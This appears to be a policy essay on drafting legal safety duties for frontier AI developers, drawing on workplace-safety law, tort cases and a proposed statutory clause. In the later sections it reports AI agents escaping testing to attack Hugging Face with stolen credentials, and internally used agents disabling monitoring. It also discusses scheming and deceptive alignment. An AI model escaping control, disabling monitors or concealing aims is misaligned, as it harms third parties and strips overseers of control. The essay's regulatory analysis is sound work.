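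OSHA tried something close to Mendeloff's remedy in 1989, when it set new or tighter limits for 376 substances in a single rule, based largely on specialists' published recommendations. Employers sued, as did unions, which thought some limits were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the existing risk was significant and the new limit feasible. The significant-risk requirement came from *Benzene*, where judges had added it to restrain regulation. It made each limit hard to defend, so making limits milder was not enough to produce more rules.

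There were other reasons for the delay at the EPA. Environmentalists accused the agency of stalling, and in 1984 a judge held its head in contempt for failing to issue rules on radioactive pollutants. The Reagan administration had also cut the agency's budget. *Vinyl Chloride* (Marchant and Brownell, 1989) emphasises a basic dispute over which factors the EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. That is a complaint about the law's vagueness more than its strictness. A clear rule requiring zero emissions might have been disastrous for industry, but it would have settled whether the EPA could consider cost, a question that took seventeen years to resolve.

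The 1990 rewrite is the best test, because the agency and the subject stayed the same. Congress itself listed 189 pollutants and required the EPA to base its standards on technology. Existing plants in a large industry generally had to match the average of the cleanest 12 per cent. The EPA then had to review the remaining risk within eight years, and Congress kept the words "ample margin of safety" for that review. By the mid-2000s the EPA had set standards for most major industrial sources, though many were late.

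That was far more than it had achieved in the previous twenty years, which strongly suggests that an achievable standard helped. But Congress had also taken over listing pollutants and provided for plant-by-plant limits if the EPA missed its deadlines, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The new standard was still strict, since most plants had to improve to match the cleanest.

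The additive and air pollution laws also failed in opposite ways because they had different defaults. A new additive stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so an overly strict test keeps out harmless products. A factory could keep polluting until the EPA acted, so when officials hesitated to use an overly strict test, people nearby kept breathing the pollutant. An AI law could have either problem, depending on whether developers need permission before release or can sell a model until a regulator makes a rule against it.

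### Whether strict rules force invention

The car industry provides the best support for the claim that demanding the impossible produces new technology. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 per cent cut in certain exhaust pollutants, and manufacturers protested that they could not meet the deadline. They began fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars in the 1975 model year. Regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, and Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides, but by the early 1980s new cars met the original targets for carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. Without the law, manufacturers would probably have had little reason to develop the converters so quickly.

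This duty differed from a promise of perfect safety because inspectors could measure exhaust and engineers knew how much they had to reduce it. A qualified duty can also push firms to innovate. In 1974 OSHA cut the workplace limit for vinyl chloride from 500 parts per million to 1, under a statute that required only what was feasible. Manufacturers called the new limit unattainable, but most met it within a few years. A firm's claim that it cannot comply is therefore weak evidence that compliance is impossible.

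### What injury figures can show

In 1974, when Britain passed its Health and Safety at Work Act, accidents at work killed 651 employees, or about 2.9 in every 100,000. In the year to March 2025 they killed 124 workers, including the self-employed, or about 0.4 in every 100,000. The figures show that a country can limit a safety duty to what is "reasonably practicable" and still become much safer. Supporters of that test sometimes credit the Act with the fall, but the figures are little evidence of whether the limit helped.

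Over the same period, Britain closed most of its coal mines and many of its steelworks and shipyards. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 workers are killed each year in heavy industry and 0.5 in offices and shops. If heavy industry's share of jobs falls from 40 per cent to 15 per cent, the national rate falls from 4.3 to about 1.9, although no workplace has become safer. Deaths had also been falling for decades before 1974, as machinery and medicine improved. The count also omits deaths from disease, such as mesothelioma, which still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, mostly because of exposure to asbestos decades ago.

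Absolute duties also continued after the Act. The machinery-fencing rule that helped Mr Frost stayed in force, in a later statute, until the 1990s, and the court in *Stark* enforced another absolute duty after that. Britain therefore became safer under a mixture of absolute and qualified duties.

Parliament's 2013 reform, which has a clearer date, removed most claims for compensation without fault. The fatal injury rate was about 0.5 per 100,000 just before the change and has mostly been a little lower since. If the threat of these claims had been preventing many deaths, the rate might have risen, so this is modest evidence against the view that strict civil liability made British employers much more careful. But insurance already paid most claims, injured workers could still sue for negligence, and other improvements could have hidden a small increase.

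Australia offers a more promising comparison. In January 2012 Queensland joined New South Wales in replacing its duty to "ensure" safety with a common duty limited to what is reasonably practicable. Victoria kept its own law, which already contained that limit. A researcher could check whether deaths fell faster or slower in the first two states than in Victoria. The national death rate fell from about 3 per 100,000 workers in 2007 to 1.3 in 2024, but much of the fall came before the new law. Differences between the states would be harder to interpret because New South Wales also changed the burden of proof, and the states have different mixes of mining, farming and office work.

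Chance also makes any effect hard to detect. If a state expects 60 deaths a year, the actual number will usually fall between about 45 and 75 by luck alone. Suppose the new duty cut deaths by a tenth, to 54. A researcher would need about 12 years of records from each of the periods before and after the change to have a 50% chance of distinguishing that improvement from luck, assuming nothing else that affects safety changed during those years.

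## Does a reasonableness test work for catastrophic AI risk?

Legislators choosing a standard for frontier AI cannot wait for decades of accident figures. An obvious candidate is the British rule that a firm must do whatever is reasonably practicable, which has applied to factories and chemical plants for fifty years. But a regulator of frontier AI would have much less to work from than a factory inspector, who can look at the machine and usually has accident records and established precautions to consult. The inspector also seldom has to consider whether the factory should exist.

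### Weighing an unknown probability

Suppose a model could cause a disaster that kills one million people, and an analyst values each death averted at £2 million, so the harm comes to £2 trillion. If the yearly probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is £20 million a year, but if it is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is £2 billion a year. Now suppose a safeguard costing £500 million a year would remove the risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £200 million a year in the first case and £20 billion in the second, so it must adopt the safeguard only in the second.

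The developer would need the safeguard if the probability of the harm was above 1 in 40,000, because 10 × £2 trillion × 1/40,000 = £500 million. Nobody can currently show whether a frontier model's risk is above or below that threshold. HSE expects the bias towards safety to make up for some of the imprecision in such estimates, but a factor of 10 cannot make up for a hundredfold disagreement about the risk. Ordinary negligence law has no such factor. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as leaving out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By his formula, the developer would need the safeguard only if the probability was above 1 in 4,000.

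However, the calculation can include this disagreement. If there is a 98 per cent chance that the lower figure is right and a 2 per cent chance that the higher one is, the average probability is about 1 in 34,000, which is enough to make the safeguard compulsory. To leave it out, a developer would have to be almost certain that the pessimists were wrong, and under a rule like section 40 of the 1974 Act it would have to prove its case. The developer also could not ignore the disaster as too unlikely, because HSE says that whether a firm must consider a foreseeable but improbable event, such as an earthquake, depends on the consequences.

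Developers can also sometimes measure what a safeguard does without knowing how likely a disaster is. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported that a training method could cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If a measure with so large an effect is also cheap, the developer should adopt it on almost any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Not knowing that likelihood therefore matters mainly when a safeguard is expensive or when the developer is deciding whether to release the model.

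Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give that example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of how AI researchers use safety cases. They also raise a harder version of the problem, which is that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm seems to be infinite. They argue that ALARP eases this problem because a firm may deploy a system once the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

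ALARP does not solve the problem if the harm is treated as infinite. A safeguard that makes the harm even slightly less likely then has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. The developer would have to adopt every effective safeguard, including not building the model.

The test therefore works only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm. At £2 million per life, eight billion lives are worth £16,000 trillion. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of losing them all would be worth £16 billion a year, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £160 billion a year. This limit is finite, but it leaves out future generations and exceeds the annual revenue of some leading developers. Since the test ignores a firm's finances, a developer that could not afford a safeguard costing less than the limit would have to stop.

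ALARP is more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding how much risk may remain, since a developer can compare two safeguards without first proving that either makes the model safe. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering the "risk owner", usually the firm, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This is a poor arrangement if a disaster would harm everyone but only the firm and its investors would profit. Under the upper limit in HSE's three-zone model, the firm could not make that decision for the largest risks.

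### Precautions in a new industry

British inspectors avoid most of these calculations by relying on relevant good practice, but frontier AI has little of it. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in other industries derive specific safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which AI developers do not yet have. American judges also lack an authoritative federal standard of care for AI, so they will probably assemble one from a patchwork of sources, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, was still discussing draft principles on AI liability in June 2026.

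Some people think this is a reason to keep the courts out. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar to whom Weil (2025) responds in *The Case for AI Liability*, considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while AI norms are so new. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have long struggled to define the standard of care for software, and warns that liability could halt the industry's dynamism.

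*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats, suggests that judges need not wait for an industry to settle its own norms. In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a gale while two tugs were towing them up the American coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

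*Operational Agency* (2026) applies this to AI developers, arguing that they have a duty to act on safety logs and risk assessments because these are now available. Cheaper tools should raise the standard further. Suppose that reviewing a month of an AI agent's logs costs £500,000 when people do it and £5,000 when another AI system does. A developer that could once reasonably have checked a small sample would have little excuse for not checking all the logs.

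The comparison is limited because everyone knew that a radio would have let the captain hear the forecast, and he could then have sought shelter. Nobody can be as confident that an automated reviewer would have noticed the one dangerous action in a million, especially as models become harder to monitor. *Hooper* is therefore a good precedent for requiring safeguards that are cheap and known to work, but a weak one for requiring experimental safeguards.

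*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that judges instead look for specific design features, arguing that most judges and juries lack expertise in machine learning. The features include a check that makes an agent ask for confirmation, and logs that show how it strayed from its task. A judge can easily check whether a developer built these. They would help a user whose agent was about to commit her to a huge sponsorship payment, but a confirmation check would not stop a terrorist, who would approve every step.

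The law could also use the most careful company as the benchmark. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that legislatures consider penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution might have prevented the harm. One company could then raise the standard for all of them. But the rule would have no effect if every leading company omitted the same precaution, the situation that worried Hand.

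A court may soon have to decide what safeguards and monitoring count as adequate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including the one in July. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

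### The developer holds the evidence

Someone harmed by an AI model can't see which tests its developer skipped, whereas anyone could find out whether a tug had a radio. She may also struggle to find an expert who can explain the evidence because, as Ramakrishnan points out, much of the expertise is inside the companies. Many independent evaluators used to work for these companies and may still own shares in them. They also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to new models.

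The Future of Life Institute (2026) uses this as an argument for strict liability, calling proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when only a few laboratories have information about the relevant choices. But a legislature can deal with missing evidence without making careful developers liable, by moving the burden of proof to developers, as Britain did with employers in 1974.

Ramakrishnan proposes a milder change that American judges could make themselves. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could infer from the behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken care. Flawed behaviour might include acts that would be serious crimes if a person committed them, such as stealing money, and breaches of clear safety expectations, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.

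This would help most when the model itself misbehaves. If a model teaches chemistry well to someone who then uses that knowledge to poison people, it has arguably worked as its developer intended. The victims would still have to show what the developer did wrong, so a law meant to cover weapons and cyberattacks would also need to shift the burden of proof in cases of misuse.

The burden of proof also affects whether developers look for dangers. A company that tests its model creates records that a victim's lawyer can use, and proof that it knew of a danger may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. Publishing them is the more dangerous form of release, and it may leave less evidence. If a criminal uses a published copy in a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder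 to prove which model he used than if he had gone through the company's servers, which can keep logs.

If the developer must prove it took care, missing tests count against it, as the missing assessment did against the Coal Board in *Edwards*. A developer may still avoid a test for fear of what it would find. Ramakrishnan suggests making companies pay extra damages if they fail to look for and disclose harmful incidents, or to hire independent investigators. He doubts that any liability rule can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and wants officials or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate.

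### When the activity is the danger

Under HSE's rule, it cannot reject a design if "the very essence or ethos of the business" depends on it. An explosives maker, for example, cannot use harmless ingredients, so an inspector has to concentrate on how the firm stores and handles the dangerous ones. The rule matters much more for AI than for most factories.

HSE thinks few firms can rely on this rule, because most can achieve the essence of their business in several ways. Whether an AI developer could rely on it depends on how its business is described. If the business is selling useful software, a less capable model would do, and an inspector could reject a more dangerous one. If the business is building superintelligence, the danger is part of the product, and the inspector could only ask for better safeguards. Letting the developer choose the description would therefore largely let it decide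 how much power the regulator had over it.

The test can still stop an activity indirectly, because a developer would not release a model if paying for the precautions made it unprofitable. But this only works if a precaution has already been invented.

Weil sees a similar gap in negligence law when a model causes harm that no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a ball flew out of a cricket ground and hit a woman in the road. The House of Lords found for the club because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years. But Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court similarly accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling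 a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan has the better account of the law. He also searched for cases about dangerously misaligned models and found none in which the developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. The companies argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. However, somebody has to be hurt before a judge can say that a company should never have released a model. For dangers too large to learn about that way, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes proposals for red lines, modelled partly on the treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those treaties prohibit certain risks outright instead of asking each government to manage them reasonably.

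### Reasonable care or strict liability

Legal scholars disagree about whether reasonable care is the right standard for AI developers. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability because developers admit that they do not know what their technology can do. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* also argues for strict liability, comparing advanced AI to blasting, as Weil does.

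Ramakrishnan's main argument for reasonable care concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Weil would subsidize beneficial work, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for blocking a particular answer. His reply is strong, and it applies to medical advice and many other everyday uses.

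It is weaker against Weil's narrower proposal, which concerns abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can draw the line clearly. A model that can carry out a whole cyberattack on a power grid may be abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether a model that only finds flaws in complicated code is, since defenders need that ability too. He thinks drawing the line depends on the same judgments about risk and benefit that negligence law already requires. A legislature could draw a rough line anyway, as California did when it defined catastrophic risk.

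In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the setting and the type of harm, rather than a single rule for all AI harms. This seems sensible, since a wrong diagnosis and an engineered epidemic have little in common beyond the use of AI.

For the largest harms, the choice is more complicated because a developer cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan illustrates this by comparing three safety programmes for a company that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster. The expected losses in the last two columns follow from his figures.

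| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money adds the cost of each programme to its own expected loss. The totals are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it has taken reasonable care. If judges would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million on it, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic one. Negligence therefore produces a safer choice, as Ramakrishnan says it should.

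But he also says that negligence would give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, and his figures do not support that. The comprehensive programme is much the best for society, because its cost and expected harm total $400 million, against $1.05 billion for the advanced one. If judges demanded it, complying would cost the developer $200 million, while keeping the basic programme would cost it an expected $60 million in total. The developer would keep the basic programme, so the stricter standard would lead to less care than a more lenient one.

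Ramakrishnan accepts that the threat of bankruptcy weakens every form of liability, and concludes that independent bodies need legal power to make developers reduce risks before anyone is harmed. A regulator that could block any release that lacked the comprehensive programme would not have to rely on the developer's fear of losing $5 billion.

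## Drafting a frontier AI safety duty clause by clause

A regulator with the power to block a release still needs a rule for when to use that power. The drafter of that rule must define the harm, choose the duty's verb and its limit, and say who proves compliance and with what evidence. The drafter must also decide who can stop a release, how the rule keeps up with the technology, and what happens after a breach. One poor choice can undermine the others, since even the strictest verb has little effect if the definition of harm leaves out most of the danger.

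### The harm, and when the duty begins

Frontier AI laws usually define the harm by its size, as SB 53 does. This keeps the main duty focused on disasters but can miss the warnings that come before them. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets and apparently hurt nobody. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack was a warning because agents that can do this to Hugging Face might also do it to a hospital.

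A drafter can handle this with two definitions, a narrow one for the main duty and a broad one for reporting. California's legislators instead narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm when they amended SB 53, according to an official California Assembly analysis. The state now alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

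The agents escaped during testing, so a duty that began on release would not have applied. SB 53 covers internal use only lightly. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A developer could train a model, use it and replace it between two summaries. The main duty should therefore begin with training and concern the risk of a catastrophe, so that officials can act before one happens.

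### The verb and its limit

HSE's *Proving the offence*, guidance for British inspectors, explains that "shall" creates an absolute obligation, so a defendant cannot argue that compliance was difficult or even impossible. But the strictness of the duty depends on the words that follow. For example, an employee "shall" take reasonable care at work, which is an absolute duty to make a limited effort. "Ensure" and "prevent" require a result. "Take measures to prevent" requires effort, but a developer might satisfy it with two weak measures unless the statute specifies how much effort is enough.

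HSE also explains how the usual limits differ. A firm that must do what is "practicable" has to take every measure that current knowledge and invention allow, whatever the cost. Under that duty, a developer might have to run every answer past ten monitoring models if ten caught slightly more attacks than nine. "Reasonably practicable" lets the developer stop when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. That test is weighted towards safety, while "reasonable care" is not.

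Another approach, used in European medical device law, is to keep a demanding phrase and define it. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which has no obvious end because an engineer can nearly always add another alarm. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) defines this as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra lock on a drug pump would prevent two fatal overdoses per 100,000 patients but cause five deaths by delaying emergency treatment. The manufacturer would not have to fit the lock. If the lock's only drawback were its cost, the manufacturer would have to fit it, because the definition does not mention the manufacturer's costs. In that respect, the definition is stricter than the British test.

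An AI statute could copy the technique, but copying the definition would be risky. The patient who benefits from a pump also bears its risk, whereas a frontier model may benefit its users while endangering other people. Under the copied definition, a large enough benefit to users could excuse a danger that those other people never agreed to. The statute would need a separate limit on the risk to people who don't use the model.

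The main wordings also differ in who must prove what and how easily an official can check compliance.

| Wording | How much it demands | Who proves what | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ensure" | The result, whatever the cost | The regulator proves that the result failed, and care is no defence | Easy after a disaster, usually impossible before |
| "Reasonable assurance" | Justified confidence, short of certainty | The developer makes its case before acting | Hard until somebody specifies enough evidence |
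| "Reasonably practicable" | Every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | In Britain, the prosecutor proves a risk and the firm proves it could not reasonably do more | Fairly easy if a code names the measure, otherwise hard |
| "Reasonable care" | What a careful developer would do | Usually the regulator or victim proves carelessness | Hard, because the developer holds the records |
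| "Publish and follow a plan" | Whatever the developer promised | The regulator proves that the plan is missing or broken | Easy if the plan is specific |

A statute could use "reasonably practicable" to decide which precautions a developer must take, and "reasonable assurance" to decide whether it may go ahead. These are separate questions, because a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still have little idea whether its model is dangerous, and it can be rightly confident in a model with few safeguards if the model is too weak to do much damage. In SB 1047, California's drafters instead replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

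### Codes that shift the burden

Although British employers bear the burden of proof, HSE advises prosecutors to present evidence of the measures an employer could have taken, because they may not be able to present it after their case closes. How far the employer fell short can also affect the sentence. British practice is therefore closer to the Australian rule in *Kirk* than *Chargot* suggests.

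An AI statute could make this the rule by requiring the regulator to name a missing measure and the developer to justify leaving it out. American legislators already shift the burden this way in some settings. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 moves the burden to the developer once a whistleblower makes an initial showing.

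Approved codes of practice make the naming easier. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE can approve a practical code after consulting other bodies and obtaining a minister's consent. Breaking the code is not itself an offence. But if a prosecutor proves that a firm did not follow a relevant provision, the court treats the matter as proved unless the firm shows that it met the legal duty another way.

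Suppose an approved AI code tells developers to let outside specialists attack a model for at least 14 days before release. A developer that allows only 10 days has not automatically broken the law, but it must show that its shorter test was good enough, perhaps because it used more testers. Under SB 53, the same developer could avoid the problem by never promising 14 days.

HSE can also approve all or part of a code that somebody else wrote. An AI regulator with the same power could take the best testing rules from one company's published framework and apply them to every developer. The regulator would then be acting on what companies disclose, which supporters of disclosure laws have mostly left to the market and the courts. This might make companies wary of publishing ambitious plans, although the leading company might welcome having its rivals held to its own standard.

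A code is slow to revise because HSE must consult and obtain consent again each time. Developers can update their own plans faster. National Law Review reports that under SB 53 they must review their frameworks every year and update them within 30 days of a material change, but each developer decides whether the new version is stricter. European medical law avoids the delay with a standard that can change without amendment. Under a recital in the sister regulation on diagnostic tests, available on EUR-Lex, manufacturers should reduce risks in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". However, a manufacturer may learn what that phrase required only when a court rules on it. For AI, a sensible compromise would let the regulator issue an urgent code immediately for six months and consult on it during that time.

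### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case shows the regulator the developer's reasoning before anything goes wrong. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal use in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, regulations made in 1992 extended the requirement to offshore installations. Operators could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case.

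A safety case has three main parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Suppose a developer claims that a novice could not use its model to make a nerve agent. Its evidence is that 200 people without training in chemistry tried for a month and failed. In the argument, the developer must explain why those people resembled real criminals, why a month was long enough, and what would happen if a criminal hired a chemist. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template that omitted this step and attached evidence directly to a claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

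Their own example starts with the claim that a frontier AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. It then divides the danger into help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each danger, the developer describes its controls during training, at release and afterwards. The developer also logs hazards and records what it did about any remaining risk.

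Most work on AI safety cases has focused on release. Feakins and colleagues object that this leads developers to argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue from the decisions they made throughout the design, and use tests as one part of the evidence. The objection is strong because a developer that waits until release to make its safety case has already made its most important choices about training.

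The other main weakness is "paper safety", where someone writes a safety case to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was only about a year old. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming its next model is safe because its last five caused no disaster.

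Some AI researchers therefore suggest that somebody else should write a "risk case" explaining how the system might be dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also say that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is a weak reason against using both. A state evaluator required to write the risk case would at least have no product to sell.

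The statute must also specify who judges the argument. If the developer does, it accepts a risk on behalf of everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests moving in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured safety argument before each run, and might eventually need approval, as companies do for rocket launches.

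If the law requires approval, the drafter must decide what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. Treating silence as refusal delays harmless models, but treating it as consent lets dangerous ones through when the regulator is short of staff. Refusal is the better default where a catastrophe is possible, provided the developer can ask a court to order a prompt decision.

### Duties a developer can always meet

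A legislature can fairly make a duty absolute if the developer controls the outcome and an outsider can check it. Duties to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, give evaluators access, or run the tests named in a code all meet both conditions. If the law had required OpenAI to report every loss of control, leaving more than 50 incidents unreported would have been a breach by itself. California must instead argue that the company misled people about its safety practices.

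A duty to make truthful statements needs more careful drafting. SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers need that exception for predictions, such as that a model will resist attack, but hardly need it for facts they can check before publishing, such as how many days they tested the model. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that a company can avoid the risk of a false statement by saying nothing, so the law should require developers to answer a list of questions.

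Shutdown is a harder case. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and ZwillGen lists this among the requirements that SB 53 left out. A developer can switch off copies in data centres it controls, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights or a thief has copied them. It also cannot promise that every automatic control will work. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. An absolute duty should therefore require something definite, such as a monthly drill in which staff cut off every copy of the model by a route that does not depend on the model's own software.

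"No misuse ever" and "no harmful output ever" fail the test because the result depends on what strangers do and on requests nobody has tried yet. The drafter has to write those aims as required precautions or as a tolerated error rate.

### What a breach should cost

California's case against OpenAI shows that penalties borrowed from a general statute can be hard to predict. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted 80 incidents against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If she counted a million misled customers instead, it would be $5 billion. A frontier AI law should define what counts as one violation and set a daily penalty for continuing breaches, such as a missing shutdown system. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices,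 which may matter more than the fine.

Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports a proposal to make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. If an escape alone were enough to convict, the proposal would repeat the problem in *Stark*, where no inspection could have found the cracked brake. A prosecutor should also have to show what the developer could have done differently.

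### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration. A real statute would also define "frontier model" and "catastrophe" and set the penalties.

1. A developer must take every reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk that a frontier model it trains, tests, uses or releases will contribute materially to a catastrophe.
2. A measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost, including any benefit the public would lose, is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The developer's ability to pay is irrelevant.
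3. If the regulator names a measure that the developer did not take, the developer must prove that the measure was not reasonably practicable or that it did something at least as effective. The regulator may name measures in an approved code.
4. Except for testing, a developer may not use or release a new frontier model until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The case must give reasonable assurance that the remaining risk is below a limit the regulator has published.
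5. Whatever the cost, a developer must report every loss of control within 24 hours of discovering it, admit the regulator's evaluators, complete the tests in the code, state accurately what it tested and found, and pass regular drills in shutting down every copy it controls.
6. If a model contributes materially to a catastrophe, its developer must compensate the victims whether or not it broke this law. A developer that breaks the duty in paragraph 1 commits a crime only if a prosecutor proves that it knew, or should have known, of a reasonably practicable measure and did not take it.

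Suppose a developer tested thoroughly but missed a new attack. It followed the code, hired outside specialists for six weeks, fixed what they found and obtained the regulator's acceptance. Criminals then split a forbidden project into thousands of innocent-looking requests from different accounts and used the answers to black out a region, causing $2 billion of damage. The regulator names comparing requests across accounts as a missing measure.

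The developer would probably win on the main duty. It can show that nobody had described this attack, and that comparing every account would have cost $300 million a year and exposed private conversations. As in *HTM*, the court would consider how likely the danger seemed beforehand. The developer would pay no penalty, but it would have to compensate the victims as far as its assets allowed. It would also have to reconsider the measure immediately, because the attack is now known. If it changed nothing and the criminals struck again, this defence would be much weaker.

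The next example is a developer that skipped a cheap, known safeguard. The code requires developers to cut their test machines off from the internet, which would cost this one $2 million a year. It leaves the connection open because the tests run faster. Its agents get out and copy another company's data, but nobody is hurt. If isolating the machines would have cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the benefit would have been $10 billion × 0.0009, or $9 million a year. That exceeds the cost even without a disproportion factor. If the estimate is ten times too high, the benefit falls to $900,000, but a disproportion factor of 3 raises the spending ceiling to $2.7 million, so the developer must still pay for the isolation.

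This developer has broken the main duty even though no catastrophe happened. It may also have committed a crime, since the measure was in the code. The company that lost its data would have to sue under ordinary law, because the clause provides compensation only for victims of a catastrophe.

The second case resembles what California alleges about OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Under the clause, that reply would not help much, just as a similar one did not help the tug owner in *Hooper*. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and tightened their internet access, so those measures were evidently possible. However, courts are often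 reluctant to treat later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness.

### Who would still object

Weil and other supporters of strict liability would welcome the compensation rule but say that it covers the wrong accidents, because a developer is least able to pay after a catastrophe. Weil would use the smaller break-in to charge the developer for the larger disaster it risked, but the clause gives the break-in's victim nothing extra. A legislature could easily extend compensation to every loss of control and require insurance. The enormous punitive awards in Weil's scheme would remain a constitutional problem.

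People who favour disclosure alone would say the clause comes too early, because a test that was useful when the regulator approved the code might be worthless a year later. The clause lets a developer use something better, but only if the regulator or a judge can recognise that it is better. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Weak evaluation is the more serious difficulty, because a regulator without enough experts will either accept safety cases it does not understand or delay them for months.

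Supporters of prohibition would object that any limit above zero accepts some chance of a catastrophe, and that the clause counts lost benefits as a reason to leave out a safeguard. The requirement of reasonable assurance partly answers these objections. If nobody understands a superhuman system well enough to estimate its risk, the regulator must refuse permission, however valuable the system. But the exception for testing would still let the developer build it, and it might escape during a test. The clause also depends on an official being willing to refuse a company that has already spent billions of dollars on the model.
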